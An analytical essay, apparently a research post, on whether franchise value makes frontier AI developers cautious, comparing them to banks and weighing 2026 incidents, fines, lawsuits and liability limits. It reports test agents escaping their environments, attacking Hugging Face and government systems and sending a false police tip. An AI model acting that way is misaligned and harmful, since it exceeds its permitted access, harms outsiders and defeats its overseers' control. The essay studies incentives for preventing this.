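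The owners would not bear all the losses if the growth did not come. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That is about five years of revenue at October's rate. If Anthropic went bankrupt, limited liability would leave its suppliers with part of the loss, much as it leaves a failed bank's insurer with part of the loss on the bank's loans, so a developer can be gambling partly with other people's money even though it has no depositors.

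### How quickly rivals catch up

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to their models, and none has led the market for long, according to Yeni Şafak. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models by only about four months, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Yeni Şafak cites.

Prices have fallen quickly too. Yeni Şafak, citing the research firm Morningstar, reports that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97 percent from the end of 2024 to autumn 2026. Part of this drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models, so the figure isn't an exact measure of how much the price of a given capability fell. But OpenAI also cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September.

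As a result, developers have to keep replacing what they sell. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its filing. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, a three-month delay is expensive, so G may be large even when the developer's total profit is small.

But a developer can lose the lead and keep its business. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because users disliked several of Anthropic's models, yet Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 45 percent from the quarter before. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13 percent in April, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. A developer's franchise may be its place among the few companies near the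 front, which could last much longer than any one lead.

V depends heavily on how long that place lasts. Suppose Anthropic had a 20 percent chance each year of falling behind for good. To justify a value of $1.3 trillion, it would then have to make about $360 billion each year it survived, instead of $130 billion. Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could harm its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's own caution can't prevent an incident at another developer, so that risk reduces V without giving Anthropic a reason to be careful.

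### Whether customers will stay

If two companies sell identical products that cost $6 each to make, neither can charge $8 for long, because the other will offer $7. The price falls to $6, and neither company makes a profit. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to remove all the profit a monopoly would make.

Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that selling access to AI models comes unusually close to this case. At least three companies make similar models at similar cost, and customers can switch between them easily. Railways could rely on local monopolies, but AI developers can't, because their competitors can serve customers anywhere. High volume is unlikely to make up for thin margins. At a net margin of 5 percent, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year to recover an investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion within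 five years. The higher revenue figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output.

Narayanan and Kapur nevertheless expect developers to escape by selling products instead of bare models. A coding assistant or office agent can build up a record of a customer's documents, habits and past work, much of which the customer would lose by switching. Workers may also get used to one system and forget how to do the job without it. In the most extreme case, an AI agent works with every team in a company and learns how the company runs, which could make it harder to replace than any ordinary business software.

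In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most of the profit from AI to go to companies other than its developers. Chip suppliers have few or no competitors, so they can charge developers a great deal. Businesses that know how to reorganise their work around AI can also profit, because Garicano and Saa-Requejo think reorganising is much harder than getting access to a good model. A tax authority that uses AI to look for fraud, for example, still has to justify every decision and hear appeals, and a better model doesn't help much with that. Cheap open models, meanwhile, limit what developers can charge. In May 2026, Anthropic charged $25 for an amount of output that cost $1.15 from the Chinese developer MiniMax.

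Even a profitable developer may have to spend everything it makes on staying ahead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare this to the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but EMI needed a rescue by 1980 because it had spent all its scanner revenue on keeping its lead. Schneier and Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that OpenAI and Anthropic may prove worthless to shareholders, however useful their work is to everyone else.

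Narayanan and Kapur reply that Garicano and Saa-Requejo treat the developers as if they could only ever sell models. The objection seems fair, since ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, but the evidence of lasting customer loyalty is still thin. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that OpenAI's store for custom versions of ChatGPT failed, and that older software companies hold much of the data that would tie customers to a developer. The threat from open models may also be weaker than it looks. A commenter on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay cited an evaluation by a US government body as evidence that Chinese open models are falling further behind, and that their makers' own test results hide this.

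Narayanan and Kapur worry that if developers lock in their customers, businesses will pay more and competition will suffer. On the competition-fragility view, the same lock-in would make developers more careful, because they would have something to lose.

### Steady rents and hoped-for profits

A protected bank received its rents every year as long as it survived. An AI developer may have the same V because investors think it has a small chance of earning enormous profits. The condition G < p·f·V is the same for both kinds of value, even though they can lead to opposite decisions.

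Suppose two developers are each worth 100. One has locked in its customers and will stay worth 100 unless something goes wrong. The other has a 10 percent chance of winning a market worth 1,000 and will otherwise be worth nothing. Each can rush out a model for an immediate profit of 5, with a 20 percent chance of an accident that would destroy the business. For both, p·f·V is 20 and G is 5, so the condition implies that both should wait. But rushing also raises the second developer's chance of winning to 15 percent if there is no accident.

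| | Steady rents | Hoped-for profits |
|---|---|---|
| Value if it waits | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the business if it rushes and avoids an accident | 100 | 150 |
| Average value if it rushes, including the immediate profit | 85 | 125 |
| Choice | Wait | Rush |

Extra risk could only reduce the bank's franchise value, but the second developer's value can rise as well as fall, so it is more like the bank's equity.

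A bigger prize doesn't make the second developer more careful. If the market were worth 10,000 instead of 1,000, the developer would have ten times as much to lose but also ten times as much to gain, so it would still rush. If we ignore the immediate profit and write w for the chance of winning if it waits and w′ for the chance if it rushes safely, rushing pays when

p·f < 1 − w/w′

A developer that is well ahead might raise its chance of winning from 60 to 66 percent by rushing, but it would rush only if p·f were below about 9 percent. A developer that is far behind has little to lose, like a nearly insolvent bank. Rushing might raise its chance from 2 to 4 percent, so it would accept a p·f of up to 50 percent.

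We can't tell from a high share price alone which kind of value a developer has, because investors could be paying for steady growth in a market with several winners or for a chance of beating everyone else. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as support for the second. In his account, the core of Anthropic's business plan is having its AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Narayanan and Kapur think it highly implausible that one developer will pull far ahead this way, and expect several to stay near the front.

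Even if they are right, developers may rush to sign up customers before those customers become tied to a competitor. Carlson and colleagues found signs of something similar in nineteenth-century towns, where banks seem to have expanded lending to keep newcomers out. A developer might become careful only after it has secured its customers, when the strongest pressure to rush has passed.

### Companies with other businesses to lose

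Anthropic gets almost all its revenue from AI, but Google and Meta also have large advertising businesses. Advertising profits are much closer to a protected bank's steady rents, and a serious accident with an AI model could reduce them too, for example if users stopped trusting the company or governments punished it.

Such a company's reason for caution depends on f multiplied by V, not on V alone. Suppose a company has an AI business worth 500 and other businesses worth 2,500, and an accident would cost it 30 percent of the first and 5 percent of the rest. It would lose 275, or about 9 percent of its value. A company worth 1,000 that does nothing but AI would lose 300 if the same accident cost it 30 percent of its value. The two companies have nearly equal reason for caution, although the first is three times as large. If the accident did not affect the first company's other businesses,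 that company would lose only 150.

The other businesses also pay for AI development, so a company can keep competing without a profitable AI product. Similarly, in Martynova and colleagues' model, a profitable core business lets a bank take a larger gamble. However, Google is building its Gemini models into the office software it already sells. The more it combines the two, the more likely it is that an accident with Gemini would also drive away software customers.

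## Does an AI developer lose its business when its product causes harm?

A bank's insolvency both harms its insurer and ends its business, so the forfeiture share f is close to 1. An AI developer can harm outsiders and stay solvent, so it loses franchise value only if customers or staff leave, regulators or courts act, or the company itself stops some of its work. For AI developers, we therefore have to estimate f from how people react to harm, and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence.

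### The rule that closes a bank

US regulators no longer wait for a bank to become insolvent. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, they must generally take a bank from its owners within 90 days once its tangible equity (equity excluding intangible assets such as goodwill) falls to 2 percent of its assets. The bank in the first example, with loans of 100 and equity of 8, would reach that point after losing a little over 6, when it could still repay every depositor. Regulators can try another remedy if they document why it would work better.

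Regulators need only a figure from a bank's accounts to take away its franchise. They don't have to prove that the bank was reckless, so a bank that was merely unlucky loses its franchise too.

An AI developer's accounts contain no such figure. Someone has to discover the harm, trace it to a particular model, show that the developer broke a law, and impose a penalty large enough to matter. If each of these four steps had a 70 percent chance of success, the developer would face that penalty only about a quarter of the time.

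Even the first step, finding out about the harm, can fail. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked another company only when that company told it, days later. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Some of the unreported incidents may have been trivial. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com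 IA* (2026).

In the earlier banking example, a careful bank switched to gambling when one failure in three was missed. A disaster would be harder to miss than a break-in, but investigators might still struggle to trace it to one developer's model.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports.

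Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August, and Google disclosed one in September. In October, Anthropic's models tried to access several government sites, and one sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

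OpenAI's models had also accessed systems at four Australian government agencies in June, in a case involving a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologised, named the agencies and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. An apology is a minor penalty compared with a bank's closure, but it could help a company keep the trust of governments that buy from it or regulate it.

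Most of these incidents happened while developers were testing models, before release. They still help in estimating f because they show how others respond when a developer's models harm people outside the company, but they don't show how customers would respond to a product that had harmed them.

### What regulators and courts could take

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act's higher fines, of up to 7 percent, are for prohibited systems, such as tools for making sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU bans non-consensual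 AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*).

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November, so a fine of 3 percent of revenue would be about $1.5 billion. If we treat its $1.25 trillion valuation as V, the fine would equal 0.12 percent of V.

A fine set as a percentage of revenue is especially weak against a company whose value lies mostly in future growth. OpenAI is worth about 25 times its yearly revenue, so a fine of 3 percent of that revenue would take about 0.12 percent of its value. The same fine would take 1.5 percent of the value of a mature company worth twice its yearly revenue.

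Losing access to Europe could cost much more. Suppose a developer earns the same profit every year, a fifth of it in Europe, and the Commission keeps its models out for six months. With the bank's discount factor of 0.9, a year's profit is a tenth of V, so the developer would lose about 1 percent of its franchise value. If its European customers never came back, it would lose 20 percent.

It is unclear whether the Commission can use these powers over the incidents of 2026. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx reports that experts think the incidents fall under this exemption. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act applies once a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market. A fined developer could therefore challenge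 the decision in court, which would delay the penalty and might overturn it.

US state laws on frontier AI cap penalties at much lower amounts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so a developer that does this could still cause harm and owe nothing under either law.

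When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, it relied on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. It wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it can prove, and it has named two OpenAI entities, the nonprofit foundation and the company that the foundation oversees. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation:

- If each of 80 losses of control counts once, the two would owe $400,000.
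- Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents. If each of these counts, the two would owe $88 million.
- To take 1 percent of OpenAI's value, the court would have to find 2.5 million violations by each of them.

The last possibility is conceivable because the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If a court counted every Californian who relied on those statements, the penalty could be very large.

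California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It isn't clear what those profits would be, since OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A court might still find that a particular product had made money.

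A court order could hurt OpenAI more than these payments. The state has asked for an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance. A nonprofit had already asked a court in September to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called that case "without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If a judge made OpenAI rebuild its test systems before training another model, the company could lose months in a business where most sales come from recent models.

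Other cases concern people who use the product. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. According to the Associated Press, they claim that its chatbots harm children and give dangerous medical advice. The Florida Attorney General had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they put speed to market and commercial gain ahead of users' safety. Limited liability doesn't cover an executive's own conduct, so if a court held Altman personally responsible, he would have more to lose than his interest in the company.

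### What they had taken by December

As of early December, no regulator or court appears to have imposed a penalty for any of the incidents described above. A coalition of US state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

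After receiving answers to its first round of questions, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that requests for information always come first and that a formal investigation could follow. She had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta in October, but the new questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

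Investigations burden a company even when they end without a fine, because staff have to collect documents and executives may have to testify. But the California Attorney General complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, its own blog posts and some redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively and would continue to. Bank regulators already have a failing bank's accounts and the power to close it, so the bank cannot keep its franchise by arguing over documents.

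### What the companies gave up themselves

The developers seem to have lost more from their own decisions than from anything a government did. In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks the stage of training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, another agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. OpenAI then announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

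OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It still launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October, so it lost sales of one product but kept expanding its range.

Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outside organisations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

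We can roughly estimate the cost of a pause by assuming that it delays all of a company's future profits by two weeks. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the delay reduces their present value by 0.4 percent, or $5 billion for a company worth $1.25 trillion.

| Possible loss for OpenAI | Amount | Share of $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Largest penalty for one violation of California's frontier AI law | $1 million | 0.00008% |
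| Penalty in the California suit, if every recorded action counts | $88 million | 0.007% |
| Largest EU fine, at $50 billion of turnover | $1.5 billion | 0.12% |
| Two-week delay to all future profits | $5 billion | 0.4% |
| Permanent closure | $1.25 trillion | 100% |

The $5 billion figure is probably too high for OpenAI's pause in August, because the company kept selling its existing models and stopped only part of its training. It could be too low if customers switched to a rival during the pause and stayed.

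A self-imposed pause also differs from a bank's closure because the developer controls how much it loses. OpenAI can stop training for two weeks and restart when it chooses, and it can shorten or skip a pause that it expects to cost too much. A bank's owners can't choose to lose only half their franchise after an insolvency. We should therefore count these pauses as part of f only to the extent that the incidents made them hard to avoid, for example because regulators, employees or customers would otherwise have reacted more strongly.

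### Whether customers, staff and investors left

OpenAI's customers did not leave in large numbers. Its revenue rose nearly 50 percent from the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, when the attack happened, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI told investors that its paying ChatGPT customers had increased slightly, to about 100 million. Businesses, which might be expected to worry more about security, provided more than half of its revenue for the first time, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026).

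OpenAI's revenue grew less than some early reports suggested. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was over $40 billion in mid-August. In late September, unnamed sources put it near $70 billion, but Blake reports that the figure later came down to $50 billion, partly because of a difference in accounting. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

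If the projections were for revenue, OpenAI had expected to sell about $15.6 billion that quarter but sold $12.5 billion. The $3.1 billion shortfall is twice the largest EU fine. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed, since OpenAI had planned to release it that quarter. But OpenAI had also cut its prices sharply, and it may have been too optimistic.

The incidents gave customers little reason to choose another developer. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that California was singling it out over a problem that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He was defending OpenAI against the lawsuit, but his point also helps explain why customers stayed, because those who left for Anthropic, Google or Meta would be moving to another company that had disclosed an incident. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third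 quarter, from more than 140 percent to about 47 percent, but OpenAI was winning back business with new models and lower prices, so the slowdown doesn't measure how customers reacted to Anthropic's disclosures.

The agents also mostly harmed people who don't pay OpenAI. A business that uses ChatGPT to write reports loses nothing when an agent breaks into Hugging Face. It might react very differently if its own data were stolen, so f is probably higher when the victims are customers.

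A developer could lose value faster through departing staff than through departing customers, because few researchers know how to train the best models. Anthropic told investors that it might fail to keep key employees, according to Boston 25 News. In its complaint, California quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" that faster progress will lead to a catastrophic loss of control in the near term. Such public concern could make recruitment harder, but researchers unhappy with one developer's safety record may not find another frontier developer much more reassuring. Many researchers also own shares or options in their employer, so damaging the company would reduce their own wealth.

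The incidents didn't drive investors away either. OpenAI's valuation rose by nearly half between March and November, and Anthropic, which went public after its disclosures, was soon worth more than at its offering. But these valuations reflect everything investors expected of the companies, so they don't isolate what the incidents cost, and OpenAI might have been worth even more without the attack.

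The share prices of Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are no easier to interpret. In the earlier example, a company had an AI business worth 500 and other businesses worth 2,500. If an incident destroyed 5 percent of the AI business's value, the company would lose only 0.8 percent of its total value, and its shares might easily move that much on an ordinary day.

### Would a disaster be different?

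If these incidents are a good guide, f is very small. Suppose it is 0.5 percent, roughly the combined cost of the largest EU fine and a two-week delay. If OpenAI could make an extra $500 million by rushing out a model, the possible loss of franchise value would deter it only if rushing added more than 8 percentage points to the probability of serious harm. If serious harm always led to closure, as a bank's insolvency does, an added risk of 0.04 percentage points would be enough to deter it.

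But the July attack did much less damage than a pathogen or a long power failure would. People who accept an apology for a break-in might not accept one for thousands of deaths. Political support for a severe response may already exist. In a poll that CBS News cites, 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control.

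The small chance of a disaster could therefore matter more than the larger chance of another limited incident. Suppose rushing adds 5 percentage points to the probability of an incident that costs 0.5 percent of V, and 0.1 points to the probability of a disaster that closes the company. On a franchise worth $1.25 trillion, the added expected loss is about $310 million from the incident and $1.25 billion from the disaster. The disaster gives the company four times as much reason for caution, even though rushing adds only one-fiftieth as much to its probability. The incidents of 2026 give us some idea of the loss from a limited incident but almost none of the loss from a disaster.

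The pauses also make it harder to judge how severely governments would have reacted. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on stopping models that misbehave. If it had kept training its models as before, regulators might have moved faster. When a company gives up a release because it fears a worse penalty, that penalty will look weaker than it was. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore be evidence that the threat was working. But we would also expect that decision if OpenAI's leaders cared about safety for its own sake, or thought that an unreliable model would sell badly.

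Penalties may still follow, though none had been imposed by December. California sued only four months after the attack, and courts often take years to decide a case of this size. But delay weakens a penalty's effect. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that arrives in five years has 59 percent of the weight it would have today, and less if the people who chose to rush expect to have left by then.

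Even a disaster might not get an AI developer shut down. California would have to act against an industry it depends on heavily. In 2026 the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state sued OpenAI anyway, but it asked for safer tests, which is much less drastic than shutting the company down. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, and the chairman of the FTC also serves on a White House task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with US leadership in AI than with regulation.

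An AI developer has no promise of rescue, but no law specifies how much harm would end its business. Its leaders have to guess, and those who expect the company to survive a disaster have less reason to prevent one.

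## How much does it matter that outsiders bear most of the harm?

Bank failures also hurt people outside the bank. The savings and loan crisis cost $180 billion, and Hellmann and colleagues cite World Bank figures showing that other banking crises cost up to 40 percent of a country's GDP. In Japan, some estimates of bad loans approached 25 percent of GDP, and Hellmann and colleagues thought the final losses could exceed 10 percent. Governments often covered much of the cost, and the shock usually spread to the rest of the economy.

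Franchise value gave bank owners a private reason to avoid failure, even though it never made banks pay for the damage failure did to outsiders. It could likewise give an AI developer's owners a private reason to avoid events that harm outsiders.

In the earlier example with a deposit rate of 1.03, a failed gamble would cost the insurer 0.53 per unit of deposits, only about 1.2 times the 0.45 that the owners would lose. It is harder to say what happens when outsiders could lose many times more than the owners.

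### Adding external harm to the condition

A developer holds back if G < p·f·V, or equivalently if p > G/(fV). This condition omits external harm, H, which falls on people who are neither owners nor customers of the developer and which the developer does not pay for. If the developer cared about these people's losses as much as its own profits, it would hold back whenever p exceeded G/H, or at an even lower p counting the owners' losses too.

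Suppose rushing would earn a developer $20 billion, its franchise is worth $1,000 billion, and an accident would do $5,000 billion of harm to outsiders. If an accident would end its business, the developer holds back only if rushing adds more than 2 percentage points to the probability of an accident. If an accident would cost it only a tenth of its franchise, that threshold rises to 20 points. If the harm to outsiders is counted too, the threshold should be no higher than 0.4 points.

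| Added probability of an accident | Owners' expected loss if f = 1 | Owners' expected loss if f = 0.1 | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $0.2 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| 5% | $50 billion | $5 billion | $250 billion |
| 25% | $250 billion | $25 billion | $1,250 billion |

If rushing adds a 1 percent risk of an accident, the developer rushes to gain $20 billion, even though outsiders lose $50 billion on average. If the added risk is 5 percent, the developer waits when an accident would close it, but still rushes when an accident would cost it only a tenth of its franchise value.

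These figures leave out what customers gain from having the model sooner. If they gained another $20 billion, the threshold above which the developer should hold back would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 points. That is still less than half the threshold at which the developer would hold back out of self-interest, even with f at 1.

If f is 1, doubling V lowers the developer's threshold from 2 points to 1, which changes its decision only when a release adds between 1 and 2 points of risk. If most risky releases add less than 1 point, the more valuable franchise makes no difference to those releases. The gap closes only when fV equals H. That would require a franchise worth $5 trillion if f is 1, or $50 trillion, roughly two-fifths of the world's annual output, if f is 0.1.

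When the harm is small, the owners may have more to lose than anyone else. If a break-in did $50 million of damage but led to a pause that cost the developer $5 billion, the developer would have reason to be more careful than the damage alone would justify. A developer that thinks only of its franchise may therefore do too little to prevent disasters, even if it works hard to prevent embarrassing incidents.

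### If the disaster destroys the developer too

If a disaster destroyed the developer along with everyone else, the forfeiture share would be 1 even without action by courts or regulators, but V would still measure only the owners' loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, made a similar point in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He said that destroying the world would be bad for the developer too, but that the developer would not feel the full harm of eight billion deaths.

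If each of those lives is valued at $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies use when they assess safety rules, the total loss is $80,000 trillion, not counting anyone who might have lived later. A developer that could gain $20 billion by rushing should then refuse if rushing added more than a 1 in 4 million chance of killing everyone. If its franchise were worth $1 trillion, its owners would lose money on average only if the added risk were above 2 percent, 80,000 times higher.

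The owners would also lose their lives, which V leaves out. A founder who owns 1.5 percent of this developer has a stake of $15 billion and would gain $300 million from rushing. If the founder values staying alive at another $15 billion, the threshold falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. To refuse a risk of one in 4 million, the founder would have to value their life and stake together at $1,200 trillion. Fear of death may well restrain a developer's leaders more than fear of losing money, but it is far too weak to make them act as if they counted everyone else's lives.

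AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) also concludes that the expected personal loss from taking an extinction risk can be small compared with the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually strongly about humanity's future. People may also think their own restraint achieves little if somebody else will take the risk anyway.

Governments and other institutions face similar problems. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, gave several reasons why they probably spend too little on preventing extinction. Two of his reasons are that future generations would bear much of the loss and that whoever reduces the risk shares the benefit with the whole world.

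### When the harm is more than a company can pay

The law could in principle close the gap by making the developer pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when a company's assets are too small for that. A company with assets A that may cause harm H chooses its spending on safety, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × min(A, H)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. If A is smaller than H, the company ignores the part of the harm that it could never pay for, so it spends too little.

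*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball on the same problem. In Ball's example, someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The lawsuits would bankrupt Anthropic long before it had paid the victims. Ball concluded that AI companies have little incentive to prevent such disasters if doing so costs them money now. Anthropic's market value has since roughly doubled, but it is still about a third of the damage in his example.

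Baker agreed with Ball about the problem but thought "little incentive" was too vague. He assumed that a company worth $800 billion would be bankrupt once it owed $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill that would not survive. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society but only $40 million to the company.

The company may still do more than these figures suggest, because the first precautions are usually the most effective. Baker's results fit a curve on which every $20 million of spending divides the probability of the attack by ten. On that curve, we get:

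| | If the company counts only its own loss | If it counts all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety | $13.3 million | $35.2 million |
| Remaining probability of the attack | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 576,000 |
| Remaining expected harm | $109 million | $8.7 million |

The company bears 8 percent of the possible harm, but it spends 38 percent of the right amount on safety and removes 78 percent of the risk. If it had twice as much to lose, it would spend another $6 million and halve the remaining expected harm. Franchise value can therefore reduce risk a lot even when it is far smaller than H, provided the company can buy safety in small, cheap steps. If the only useful precaution were a three-month delay that cost billions, a company with an expected loss of $40 million would not take it.

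Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it was careless. A company that takes enough care then pays nothing, which is a bigger reward than a slightly lower chance of having to pay. With Baker's figures, it would spend the full $35.2 million as long as it had about $1.8 trillion to lose, compared with $5 trillion if it had to pay however careful it had been. But a court would have to know how much care was enough, which is difficult when even the developers don't fully understand the technology.

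Having too few assets to compensate victims can also make safety cheaper for a company. If an accident would take everything the company has, the money it spent on safety comes out of what its victims would have received. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that this matters little for rare disasters. If an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening, the effect reduces the expected cost of safety by only about 1 percent.

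### Whether frontier developers could pay

How much this matters depends on the size of the harm. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) described an "extreme judgment-proof problem", because after an existential catastrophe there might be hardly anyone left to hold responsible. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout tested a much smaller liability of $20 billion. He chose this amount because it seemed to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company.

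Trout thought it very implausible that such a bill would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but he thought it could well bankrupt startups such as Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Neither seemed to have enough cash to pay, so they would have had to raise money from investors, who might have rushed to sell their shares instead.

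Trout used valuations of about $60 billion for Anthropic and $300 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic has since become much richer, and the $131 billion in cash it held before its share sale would cover $20 billion several times over. But neither Anthropic nor any other company in the industry could pay $5 trillion.

To his own surprise, Trout concluded that other problems mattered more than judgment-proofness. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would behave much differently if their companies always had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, and the sums are far below the harm in Ball's example, but it fits the calculation above. With G at $20 billion and an added risk of 1 percent, putting an extra $80 billion at stake would raise the developer's expected loss by only $0.8 billion.

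Trout also objected that Shavell's kind of model counts only the assets a company has today. A bankrupt company loses its future profits too, just as a failed bank loses its franchise. Drawing on a model of polluting firms by Evans and Gilpatric (2017), Trout called the wish to avoid this loss a survival motive, which is the same motive that the franchise-value argument attributes to banks.

The survival motive matters because the owners may lose much more than the victims could collect. A developer's value lies largely in its staff and their know-how, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the staff left during a bankruptcy, the owners could lose a franchise worth $1 trillion while the victims recovered only a small part of that.

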